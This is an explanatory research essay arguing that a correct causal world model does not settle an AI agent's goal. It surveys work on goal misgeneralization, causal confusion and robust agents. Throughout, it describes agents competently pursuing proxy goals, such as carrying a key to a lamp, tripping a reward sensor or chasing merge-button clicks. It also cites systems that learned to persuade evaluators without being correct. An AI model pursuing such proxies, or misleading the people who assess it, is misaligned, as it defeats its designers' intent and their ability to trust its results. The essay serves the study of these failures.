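# Why a correct causal model of the world does not settle an AI agent's goal

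## World models, goals and proxies

In goal misgeneralization, a trained AI agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. Many known cases look like confusions between a cause and something that merely accompanied it, so a natural proposal is to have agents learn the causal structure of their environment. But the reward an agent received can have several real causes, and the agent can represent all of them correctly and still pursue the wrong one.

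### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the training reward, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training favours policies with a high return, which is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards over time. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

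Suppose designers want an agent that opens chests. They train it in rooms that each contain a locked chest, a key somewhere on the floor, and a lamp beside the chest. When a sensor in the lid detects that the chest has opened, the training program gives a reward of 1. The intended goal is the outcome the designers want in every situation, which here is an open chest. A proxy is anything else an agent can pursue and still earn about as much reward in training. For example, an agent that takes the key to the lamp does as well in these rooms as one that takes it to the chest.

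After training, the agent may encounter rooms with the lamp in another corner, or with five keys and one chest. Researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift and the new situations out-of-distribution. The agent never received a reward in such a room during training, so its behavior there depends on how it generalizes.

### Causes and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A influences B when the other variables stay fixed. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, start from a graph with two variables:

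sprinkler → green grass

In the example, the sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green if the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time if it is off. The grass is therefore green 51% of the time (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3), and someone who sees green grass should infer that there is about a 59% chance the sprinkler was on (0.30/0.51).

An intervention is an outside change that sets a variable or alters how it is produced. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x. Under do(sprinkler = on), someone switches the sprinkler on regardless of whether it would have been on otherwise, and the grass is certain to turn green. Under do(grass = green), someone paints the lawn, and the chance that the sprinkler was on stays at 30% rather than rising to 59%, because painting the grass has no effect on the sprinkler.

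Observed frequencies alone cannot determine what an intervention would do. The same percentages fit a graph with the arrow reversed, in which green grass switches on the sprinkler. In that graph, do(sprinkler = on) would leave the grass green only 51% of the time. A causal world model is a representation of the environment that correctly predicts both what an observer would normally see and what would happen under interventions.

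Adding nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it is scored on turns a causal graph into a causal influence diagram. If Mr Jones looks at the weather, decides whether to run the sprinkler and cares about the colour of the lawn, then rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision node and the greenness of the grass is a utility node. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses these diagrams to treat distribution shifts as interventions. For example, when an AI that answers questions about weather reports starts to receive reports from a hotter country, the temperature variable gets a new distribution, with a mean of 20°C instead of 10°C, and the rest of the graph stays the same.

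Causal knowledge matters so much for competence because an agent with a correct causal world model can work out what its actions will do after a shift it never encountered in training. But the causal diagram also keeps the utility separate from everything else. Friedl and colleagues split a training environment into a descriptive part, which contains only chance variables, and a training objective. A complete account of the descriptive part does not specify the objective.

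### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent earning low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The paper gives the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that ran past a coin to the place where coins had always been in training.

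To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One explanation averages over possible goals:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of the goal R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), is a similar average over "devices", policies that are not optimizing for anything. If the test reward is low and the first quantity is on average larger than p_dev(τ), the agent has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

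Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system in a new situation has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well. Its behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view the system, without further tuning, as doing well at that goal.

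The two definitions differ when the agent could not have done the intended task anyway. Suppose the new rooms have a type of lock that the chest agent cannot open, and the agent walks purposefully to the lamp. Langosco and colleagues would count this case because the reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would count it only if a little tuning would have taught the agent to open the lock. Their definition is more useful for asking what causal knowledge can do, since it excludes cases in which the agent lacked some skill.

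Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither paper specifies how badly an agent must perform to meet its definition. Langosco and colleagues leave "low reward" undefined, and Shah and colleagues set no reference value. Theoretical work often measures the shortfall as regret, the expected utility a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues object that regret cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal agent from one that does harm.

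A failure of capability looks different from the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner, steering competently around obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past rewards. Its score was lower than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random.

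Goal misgeneralization also differs from misspecification, where the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The obvious fix there is better feedback. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal.

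### An agent with two learned models

The difference between competence and goal is easiest to see in an agent that keeps them in separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planning agent with two learned models. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each next state after an action, and the reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a given state. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works this way. It estimates the current state from its observations and generates many possible action sequences. It uses the transition model to predict where each sequence leads and the reward model to score the predicted states, then refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest total predicted reward.

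Now give the chest agent this design. Two reward models fit its training record equally well. One assigns 1 to an open chest, and the other assigns 1 to arriving beside the lamp with a key in hand. Then move the lamp to the far side of the room:

| Plan | Predicted result | Score if the reward model tracks the chest | Score if the reward model tracks the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the key to the chest | Chest opens | 1 | 0 |
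| Carry the key to the lamp | Chest stays shut | 0 | 1 |

The transition model is right about both plans, but an agent whose reward model tracks the lamp will still carry its key to the lamp and leave the chest shut. More practice at prediction will not help, because the transition model learns from sequences of states and actions that contain no reward, so improving it does not change the last column. Ngo and colleagues point out that better prediction could even make matters worse. A poor planner might never reach the lamp, or might come across the chest by accident on the way, whereas a good planner will reliably reach the lamp.

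Designers still build agents this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. Its world model first learns to predict video. The designers then add a part that predicts rewards and a policy that chooses actions, and they train the policy inside the world model's simulations to maximize the predicted reward.

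Hafner and colleagues also keep information about the current task out of the world model, so that its predictions depend directly on actions and not on what the player was trying to do. They describe this as a guard against causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a correlate of what it is modelling for a cause. This protects the predictions about the world, but the reward model learns from labelled rewards, so any ambiguity in those labels still affects it. A robot-control system in *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) similarly separates video prediction from the estimate of task progress, and its designers can update that estimate without changing what the video predictor is trained to predict.

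Many agents have no such separate parts. A single network may turn observations directly into actions, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks of this kind plan towards outcomes they represent internally. For these agents, "goal" has to mean the outcome that the behaviour competently advances. Shah and colleagues use the word this way, and explicitly do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

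Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an agent's goal can be identified objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might be after cheese in general, that particular piece, or relief from hunger. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour does. They are probably right that no observer can identify an agent's goal without first deciding which candidates to compare. But the argument about causal models needs only two named candidates, such as the chest and the lamp, that call for different actions in some situation. An observer can then put the agent in that situation and see what it does.

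### Three relations between a proxy and reward

The reward in the chest rooms has a short causal history, and the lamp plays no part in it:

key in hand → chest open → sensor registers the opening → reward

A proxy can stand in one of three relations to this chain, and an intervention brings out which one it is.

- A non-causal correlate accompanies reward in training without helping to produce it. The lamp is one: move it, and the reward stays with the chest.
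- An upstream proxy helps bring about the intended outcome. The key is one: take it away, and the chest stays shut and the reward stops.
- A downstream proxy lies between the intended outcome and the reward. The sensor's signal is one: trip the sensor by hand, and the reward arrives although the chest is still shut.

Discussions of goal misgeneralization often fail to distinguish proxies that merely accompany reward, like the lamp, from proxies that help bring it about, like the key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that kept gathering keys it had no use for, and Ngo and colleagues attribute this to "spurious correlations" between rewards and features of the environment. They give the same explanation for a possible future agent that acquires resources for their own sake because so many real tasks require resources. "Spurious" is accurate for the lamp, but a key really does open the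 chest, and money really does help to get things done. Calling these correlations spurious implies that an agent with a better grasp of causes would discard keys and money as goals, when that understanding would confirm that they matter.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a downstream proxy. They imagine a programming AI whose designers wanted it to make useful changes to a codebase, but which learns to pursue human clicks on the "merge" button that accepts a proposed change. Its training rewarded such clicks, and for a long time the best way to get them is to write good code.

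The thesis to test is that a causal world model exposes non-causal correlates but does not determine whether the agent pursues the intended goal or one of its upstream or downstream proxies. The first part holds only if the agent's causal model includes the reward as a variable and something ties the agent's goal to the causes that the model identifies. The planning agent above had a perfect transition model of the room, but its reward model tracked the lamp. Together, the two conditions rule out the lamp as the agent's goal.

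The key, the open chest and the sensor's signal all remain possible goals, because changing any one of them changes the reward. A good causal model also represents how they differ, which lets an agent plan competently for whichever one it pursues. If two of these goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation (a condition known as goal-environment ambiguity), the training reward does not settle which one the agent pursues either.

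More varied training might settle the agent's goal. In a room with spare keys, collecting extra keys brings no reward, which is evidence against keys being the goal. The sensor is harder to rule out, because the training reward follows the sensor whenever its reading doesn't match the state of the chest.

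## The case for causal representations as a remedy

An agent that takes its key to the lamp is pursuing something that accompanied reward in training but did not cause it. Some researchers hold that this kind of causal confusion explains goal misgeneralization in general. If they are right, an agent that learns the correct causal structure will not end up with a wrong goal.

### The brake light

The idea began in imitation learning, where a system learns from recordings of an expert rather than from reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with two networks that learn to drive. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other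 sees only the road. Both predict the human driver's actions well on recorded data, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on.

This rule works on the recordings because braking lasts for a while, so a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. It fails once the network is driving, because the light then depends on the network's own actions. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off. An intervention such as switching the light on by hand would expose the mistake, because the human driver would carry on as before.

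De Haan and colleagues point to signs of the same problem in another group's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

### Choosing between causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy with small networks on simple tasks, so their work is now dated. It is still a clear example of what learning the right causal structure involves.

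If an observation has n variables, each of them either influences the expert's action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A list G of ones and zeros describes each graph, with a one for every variable that counts as a cause. A single network f learns a policy for all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X ⊙ G multiplies each variable by its one or zero, so the network receives only the variables that G marks as causes. Training picks G at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's actions from the remaining variables. In the driving example, the result would include one policy that relies on the road, one that relies on the light and one that relies on both.

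The next step is to choose between these policies by intervening in one of two ways. In the first, an algorithm finds the situations where the policies disagree most, such as a pedestrian ahead with the light off, and asks the expert what to do. In the second, the algorithm lets one policy act for a whole episode, records the total reward, and repeats this with other policies. It uses linear regression to estimate how much each variable adds to the reward, then concentrates on the more promising graphs. This greatly reduces the amount of testing, because the 30 variables used for the Atari game Pong allow more than a billion graphs.

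Statistics on the recordings could not replace these interventions. A standard test for causes checks whether a variable carries any information about the expert's action beyond what the past provides. In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to leave a valley, one true cause shared 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action and the irrelevant variable shared 0.654. Given the past, these figures fell to 0.019 and 0.027. The past almost completely determines the present state in this task, so the test would wrongly indicate that nothing in the present state causes the action.

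To create causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five tasks. Imitators given this information needed far more demonstrations to do well, or never did well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other imitators but scored lower.

Choosing graphs by reward removed most of the damage. In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method identified the true causes and performed nearly as well as an unconfused imitator within tens of episodes. GAIL, a rival method that trains an imitator until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and one other Atari game, choosing by reward matched imitators trained without the added record. Asking the expert worked less well and did not help in the Atari games.

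The method also needs the right variables. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three variables so that each new one mixed causes with the irrelevant record, the reward after 30 test episodes dropped from −137 to −145. With 20 expert queries in place of the test episodes, it dropped from −140 to −165. This is why later proposals refer to causal representations: a learner that starts from pixels has to find meaningful variables before it can work out how they affect each other. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the search by assuming that the misleading variable is the previous action. This makes the method simpler, but it works only if someone already knows which variable is misleading.

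### From actions to goals

These experiments tested for the causes of an expert's actions. Applying the same method to goals means replacing the action with the reward and looking for the features of a situation that produce that reward.

In the chest rooms, moving the lamp across the room distinguishes the reward model that tracks the lamp from the one that tracks the chest. If the agent then takes its key to the lamp, the lamp model predicts a reward of 1, but the agent gets 0. If it takes the key to the chest, the lamp model predicts 0, but the agent gets 1. One such room is enough to reject the lamp model, which a million more of the original rooms could not do.

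The correction also carries over to rooms unlike any the agent trained in. As long as the reward still depends on the chest, a planner that uses the corrected reward model will go to the chest wherever the lamp is, and even if there is no lamp. The remedy therefore works for non-causal correlates, provided that someone tests the agent in a room where the two candidate goals earn different rewards, and that the agent's goal follows the corrected model.

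### Hidden causes in a fixed dataset

The imitators above could try out policies in their environment, but large AI models learn mostly from a fixed dataset. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (Kirk and Krueger, 2022) argues that this may leave them causally confused even if the dataset is huge and varied.

Their example is a model that uses whether people are wearing shorts to predict whether they will buy ice cream, and has no data on the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not. Suppose it is sunny for 80% of the people wearing shorts in one town and 20% in another. The right prediction is then 77% in the first town (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25) and 38% in the second. A model that learns from equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns, with no label for the town, will predict 57.5% everywhere.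 Adding more data from both towns will not help. The model would be even worse for choosing actions, since giving people shorts does not make them buy ice cream.

Kirk and Krueger suggest that the same confusion could affect an agent's goal. If the agent's representation of its goal relies on an unreliable correlation, it may competently bring about changes that earn no reward. A model's own actions can also create situations where a correlation no longer holds, as with the brake light. Kirk and Krueger think the most important and least certain question is whether fine-tuning can correct the representations. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more targeted set of data or feedback.

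One reply is that the correct causal model is usually also the best predictor, so a large enough network will find it anyway. There is now some evidence for this. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of the brake-light problem and found that deeper networks learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle rather than the light. They also trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games from recordings of human players. They then swapped some of the images for others from the same game, leaving the record of past key presses unchanged, to see what the models relied on. Predictions changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except when data was very scarce. These models therefore relied more on the screen and were less likely to repeat their last action.

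This does not refute Kirk and Krueger's argument, which applies when the data leaves out a cause. The toy network's data included the obstacle, whereas the ice cream model's data left out the sun. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests imitators in tasks with hidden causes. When the distribution of those causes changed, every ordinary method fell to nearly 0% success. Versions with a causal correction to their observations generally kept much more of their performance, although one also scored 0% in the hardest mazes.

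Language models struggle with hidden causes too. *CausalGame* (2026) tested them in games with hidden confounders and faulty measurements, where the best possible survival rate was about 82%. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, survived 66.8% of the time, and giving it the largest reasoning budget lowered this to 65.4%. In robotics, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard. For example, some robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each form of the problem has needed either its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training.

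A fixed dataset can still teach an agent how to investigate causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert who first experimented on a system of five variables and then used the results to maximize one of them. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E. In new systems where D was the main influence on E, the agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. This result is encouraging for competence after deployment, but a cue indicated which variable to maximize, so the agent only had to learn from its experiments how to reach that goal.

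### Telling the agent more about the task

*Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives the strongest version of the causal diagnosis. It calls goal misgeneralization a direct consequence of causal confusion, and suggests that an agent may learn the wrong goal when a correlate is easier to learn than the true cause. It considers three remedies: interventions, more varied training data, and a better description of the task. It favours a better description, because interventions become harder as more training relies on fixed datasets, and more varied data may leave a correlation intact if nobody knows it is there.

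The argument for better descriptions treats a reward as a compressed message about what the designers want. Write H for entropy, a measure of how much information something contains. The thesis expects that

H(reward) < H(instruction in ordinary language) ≤ H(intended task)

A reward that leaves out too much can fit several tasks, and an instruction can rule some of them out. The first inequality is a conjecture about how people describe tasks in practice. A vague instruction could easily contain less information than a detailed reward.

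An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports the idea that language can help. Their agents learned from demonstrations in which the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the demonstrations could not reveal which feature mattered. The agents were also trained to predict written explanations of the choices. Those whose explanations mentioned shape later tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture tended to choose the one with the unique texture.

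But this success also counts against the thesis's diagnosis. The agents saw the same kind of demonstrations but learned different goals depending on the explanations they received. The explanations helped by adding information about which feature was wanted. A learner that made no mistakes about causes would have needed that information too, so it is misleading to call every such ambiguity causal confusion.

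### A causal model of human preferences

A further proposal, from 2023, is to model human preferences themselves using causal representation learning, a set of techniques for finding high-level causal variables in low-level data such as images. The rest of the system could remain an ordinary neural network. Later work on causal methods for reward models has a similar aim.

Such a model could help an agent identify gaps in its knowledge. If two features have always occurred together, the agent could ask for a demonstration in a setting that separates them. In the chest rooms, it might ask its designers to show it what to do when the lamp is far from the chest. The model could also represent uncertainty about causes the agent has not observed, and it should carry over to new environments if the underlying mechanisms stay the same. The proposal recommends testing these ideas first on simple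 grid worlds and on known examples of goal misgeneralization.

The proposal acknowledges that finding causal structure is hard even when the variables are known, and that no method can separate features that are perfectly correlated in the data. In some cases it may be impossible to identify human preferences from the available evidence.

The proposal also acknowledges that an agent that has learned human preferences may not optimize them. The chest agent could correctly predict that its designers want the chest open and still plan with a reward model that tracks the lamp. The proposal does not explain how to direct an agent's planning towards the preferences it has learned. It leaves open the research question of how far training can produce an agent that reliably pursues the goal it believes it should have.

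## What a robust agent must know about its world

The proposals for causal representations treat causal knowledge as something designers have to add to an agent, but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must already have it. An agent that copes well with enough new situations cannot be relying only on habits and shortcuts, because an observer who knows what it is trying to maximize can reconstruct a causal model of its environment from its choices. This is a strong reason to expect very capable agents to have causal knowledge, but not to expect them to have the goal their designers intended.

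### The task and the shifts

The theorems concern a causal influence diagram with one decision, one utility and any number of chance variables. Each chance variable has a finite number of possible values and a table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes. For example, a weather forecaster's diagram might contain air pressure and rain as chance variables and the forecast as the decision. The utility is 1 if the forecast is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

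Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any chance variable that affects the utility. Forecasting meets this condition because a forecast does not change the weather.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise an agent could follow one fixed policy everywhere and would need to know nothing.

They represent changes to the environment as local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with a function of that value, written do(V = f(v)). Forcing rain and shifting an object three steps to the left are both local interventions. The function cannot depend on other variables, because the observer doesn't yet know which variables influence which. If pressure influences rain, for instance, an intervention that made pressure depend on rain would create a loop.

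A mixture of local interventions applies one intervention, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the chance variables, so an agent that copes with every mixture is very robust.

The agent is a function that takes an intervention σ and returns a policy π_σ. It learns what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, and so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms to make good decisions.

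An agent satisfies a regret bound δ if, after every intervention σ, its policy comes within δ of the best possible expected utility:

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

Here π*_σ is the best policy under σ. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal under every intervention.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers optimal agents. For almost all diagrams that meet the assumptions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every ancestor of the utility. An ancestor is a variable that influences the utility directly or through other variables. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

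Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. Their policies determine an approximate causal model, and when the regret bound δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links, but it does not add false ones. Richens and Everitt tested this in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They recovered the correct causal structure about 90% of the time, even when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two possible decisions.

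Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to work out an optimal policy after any intervention that changes how variables get their values. This holds for any utility that depends on the decision and the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

Theorems 2 and 3 together show that approximate causal knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness. Surprisingly, an agent's choices reveal how variables it has never observed affect one another, even though the agent only has to compare the expected utilities of its options to choose well.

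### Where the forecast flips

The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's best choice changes. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the agent has to forecast "rain" or "dry" without seeing any evidence. It scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Now suppose a machine forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The agent knows q, and the chance of rain is now

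q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q

The best forecast is "dry" when this is below 0.5 and "rain" when it is above. It therefore flips at q = 0.375.

An observer who doesn't know how often it rains can work backwards from the flip. If p is the unknown chance of rain, then q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 at the flip, so

p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

The observer can find the flip by trying many random values of q between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent forecasts "dry". The proportion will approach 0.375.

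Now take a second agent that scores 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one. It flips at the same point but makes the opposite choices:

| Probability of forcing rain | Chance of rain | Agent rewarded for correct forecasts | Agent rewarded for wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Dry | Rain |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Dry | Rain |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | Either | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Rain | Dry |
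| 1 | 1 | Rain | Dry |

The general proof works in the same way. Let Δ(σ) be the expected utility of one decision minus that of another under an intervention σ. The observer mixes σ with a second intervention σ′, which has probability q. At the flip, the two decisions are equally good:

(1 − q)Δ(σ) + qΔ(σ′) = 0

The observer chooses a σ′ that fixes every chance variable, so Δ(σ′) follows directly from the utility function. The observer can then use the flip to calculate Δ(σ), which depends on the unknown probabilities. For the first forecaster, the expected utility of "rain" minus that of "dry" is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in ordinary weather and 1 when rain is certain. For the second, these values are 0.6 and −1. Only the signs differ, so the solution is q = 0.375 for both.

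The observer can use the same method to find causal arrows. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% when pressure is low and 10% when it is high. The forecast flips at q = 1/6 if the observer holds pressure low and at q = 4/9 if the observer holds it high. These values differ, so pressure must influence rain. In a larger diagram, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back through their causes, choosing interventions so that each new equation has only one unknown.

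If the agent is imperfect, the observer can estimate the chance of rain only approximately. With a regret bound of 0.1, the first forecaster could switch anywhere between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, because the wrong choice in that range has a regret of at most 0.1. The observer's estimate could then be anything from 0.11 to 0.27. With a regret bound of 0.01, the estimate would be between 0.19 and 0.21.

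### One model, many goals

The two forecasters have the same knowledge and opposite goals. Someone who relied on the second would do worse as its knowledge became more accurate. If that forecaster wrongly believed that rain falls on 80% of days, it would forecast "dry" in ordinary weather and would usually be right by accident.

The observer can reconstruct an agent's knowledge only because the theorems take the utility as given. An observer who is wrong about the utility can also be wrong about what the agent knows. Suppose a third forecaster scores 3 for correctly forecasting rain and 1 for correctly forecasting a dry day. It will switch to "rain" once the chance of rain reaches 25%, which happens at q = 0.0625. An observer who assumed that both correct forecasts were worth the same would conclude that the agent expects rain on about 47% of days.

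An observer with enough control could correct this mistake. If the machine forces rain on some days and dry weather on all the others, the ordinary weather no longer matters. The third forecaster would still switch at a 25% chance of rain, which would show that it values correct forecasts of rain three times as much as correct forecasts of dry weather. But this only reveals the goal the agent already has, which may not be the intended one.

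Theorem 3 shows that one causal model supports optimal policies for any utility over its variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence, because an agent that learns a causal model to do one task well has what it needs for others. Since the same model can serve many goals, it does not determine the agent's goal. An agent could use it to produce correct forecasts, wrong forecasts or as many forecasts of rain as possible.

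### Which variables an agent has to model

The reconstruction covers only the ancestors of the utility. Suppose rain wets the pavement, but the forecaster neither sees the pavement nor is scored on it. The forecaster could then be perfectly robust without modelling the pavement. If the forecaster does look at the pavement before forecasting, the pavement influences the forecast and therefore the utility, so the forecaster has to know how rain affects the pavement.

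It is reasonable to infer that what an agent models can limit its possible goals without determining which one it has. An agent with no representation of the pavement cannot plan to keep it dry. An agent that models rain could aim to increase it, reduce it or only predict it. Richens and Everitt do not prove this. Their theorems specify which variables a robust agent must model, but the agent may model others, perhaps because its designers also trained it to predict video.

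In the chest rooms, this limit depends on which utility the agent is robust for. If the utility is an open chest and the agent never observes the sensor, the key is an ancestor of the utility but the sensor is not. An agent could then open chests in every kind of room without knowing that the sensor exists, so it could not plan to trip the sensor. But training scores the agent on the reward it receives. An agent that can maximize this reward robustly, even when the sensor is faulty, has to model the key, the chest and the sensor. It could then pursue any of the three as a goal. The limit would therefore do little to prevent a capable agent from pursuing a proxy that lies on the causal path to its reward.

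### What kind of knowledge this is

The theorems show that an agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent consults such a model when it decides. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an explanatory post about the paper, therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. The observer chooses the variables, and the method reveals what the agent's behaviour implies about their causal relationships. The post compares this to inferring a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't show that the person calculates utilities.

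This criticism matters for any plan to find an agent's world model inside its network and attach the right goal to it. The theorems support the claim that robust behaviour requires information about causes, but they do not guarantee that a separate part of the agent contains that information.

The post also objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, whereas these agents are told which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply convincingly that adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard as adapting to a known one, since an agent can always ignore what it is told. Any agent that succeeds without being told must therefore have the same knowledge.

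A more serious limit is that Theorems 1 and 2 require robustness to local interventions on every environment variable, which no real agent is likely to achieve in a complicated environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer interventions to have less complete causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much less.

The theorems also do not show that training will produce a robust agent. If an agent's training data fits several causal models and nothing else rules any of them out, the agent cannot learn which is correct, so it cannot be robust to the full range of changes. This is consistent with the earlier argument that more data does not help when the data leaves out a hidden cause.

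### When decisions change the environment

A forecast does not change the weather, but the chest agent changes its environment by picking up keys and opening locks. Researchers call a decision mediated when it affects the utility through such changes. The original theorems exclude mediated decisions, and therefore most of reinforcement learning, although Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to these cases.

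Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that such an extension is possible in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with an AI agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agent gains utility when the grass is wet but loses some when it uses the sprinkler.

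Their algorithm also looks for flips. In one example, the decision affects a variable B, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches another variable, A. The observer wants to know whether B influences A. Setting B by hand stops the decision from affecting it. The observer can then work out from the flips that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1, which means that B influences A.

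The workshop version assumes more prior knowledge than the original theorems. The observer must already know the full utility function, which variables the decision directly affects, and how it affects them. The agent must also be optimal, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on a version for agents that make mistakes. The extension makes it more plausible that the theorems apply to agents like the one in the chest rooms, but the agent would have to be far more reliable than any that current training produces.

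Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that, under certain conditions, an observer who can query a single robust agent can reconstruct the whole causal model and then work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. In this practical sense, causal knowledge is independent of goals. The observer could use what it learned from one agent's behaviour to advise another, as long as the model includes the variables that matter to the second agent.

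They extend the method to tasks with many steps by treating the variables at two consecutive moments as parts of one diagram. This works when the rules of the environment stay the same over time. On a farm, irrigation may not affect the soil during the rainy season, so an observer who saw only two rainy days would infer that it never does. To discover the effect, the observer would have to repeat the procedure in the dry season or include the time of year as a variable.

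### Agents that take a goal as an input

The forecasters each had one fixed utility, but many newer agents receive a goal as an instruction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this kind, whose policies map the history so far and a goal to an action.

The environments have a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. The world model to recover is the set of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), as in the planning agent's transition model. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or on the next step. Goals can also form sequences or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative sequence.

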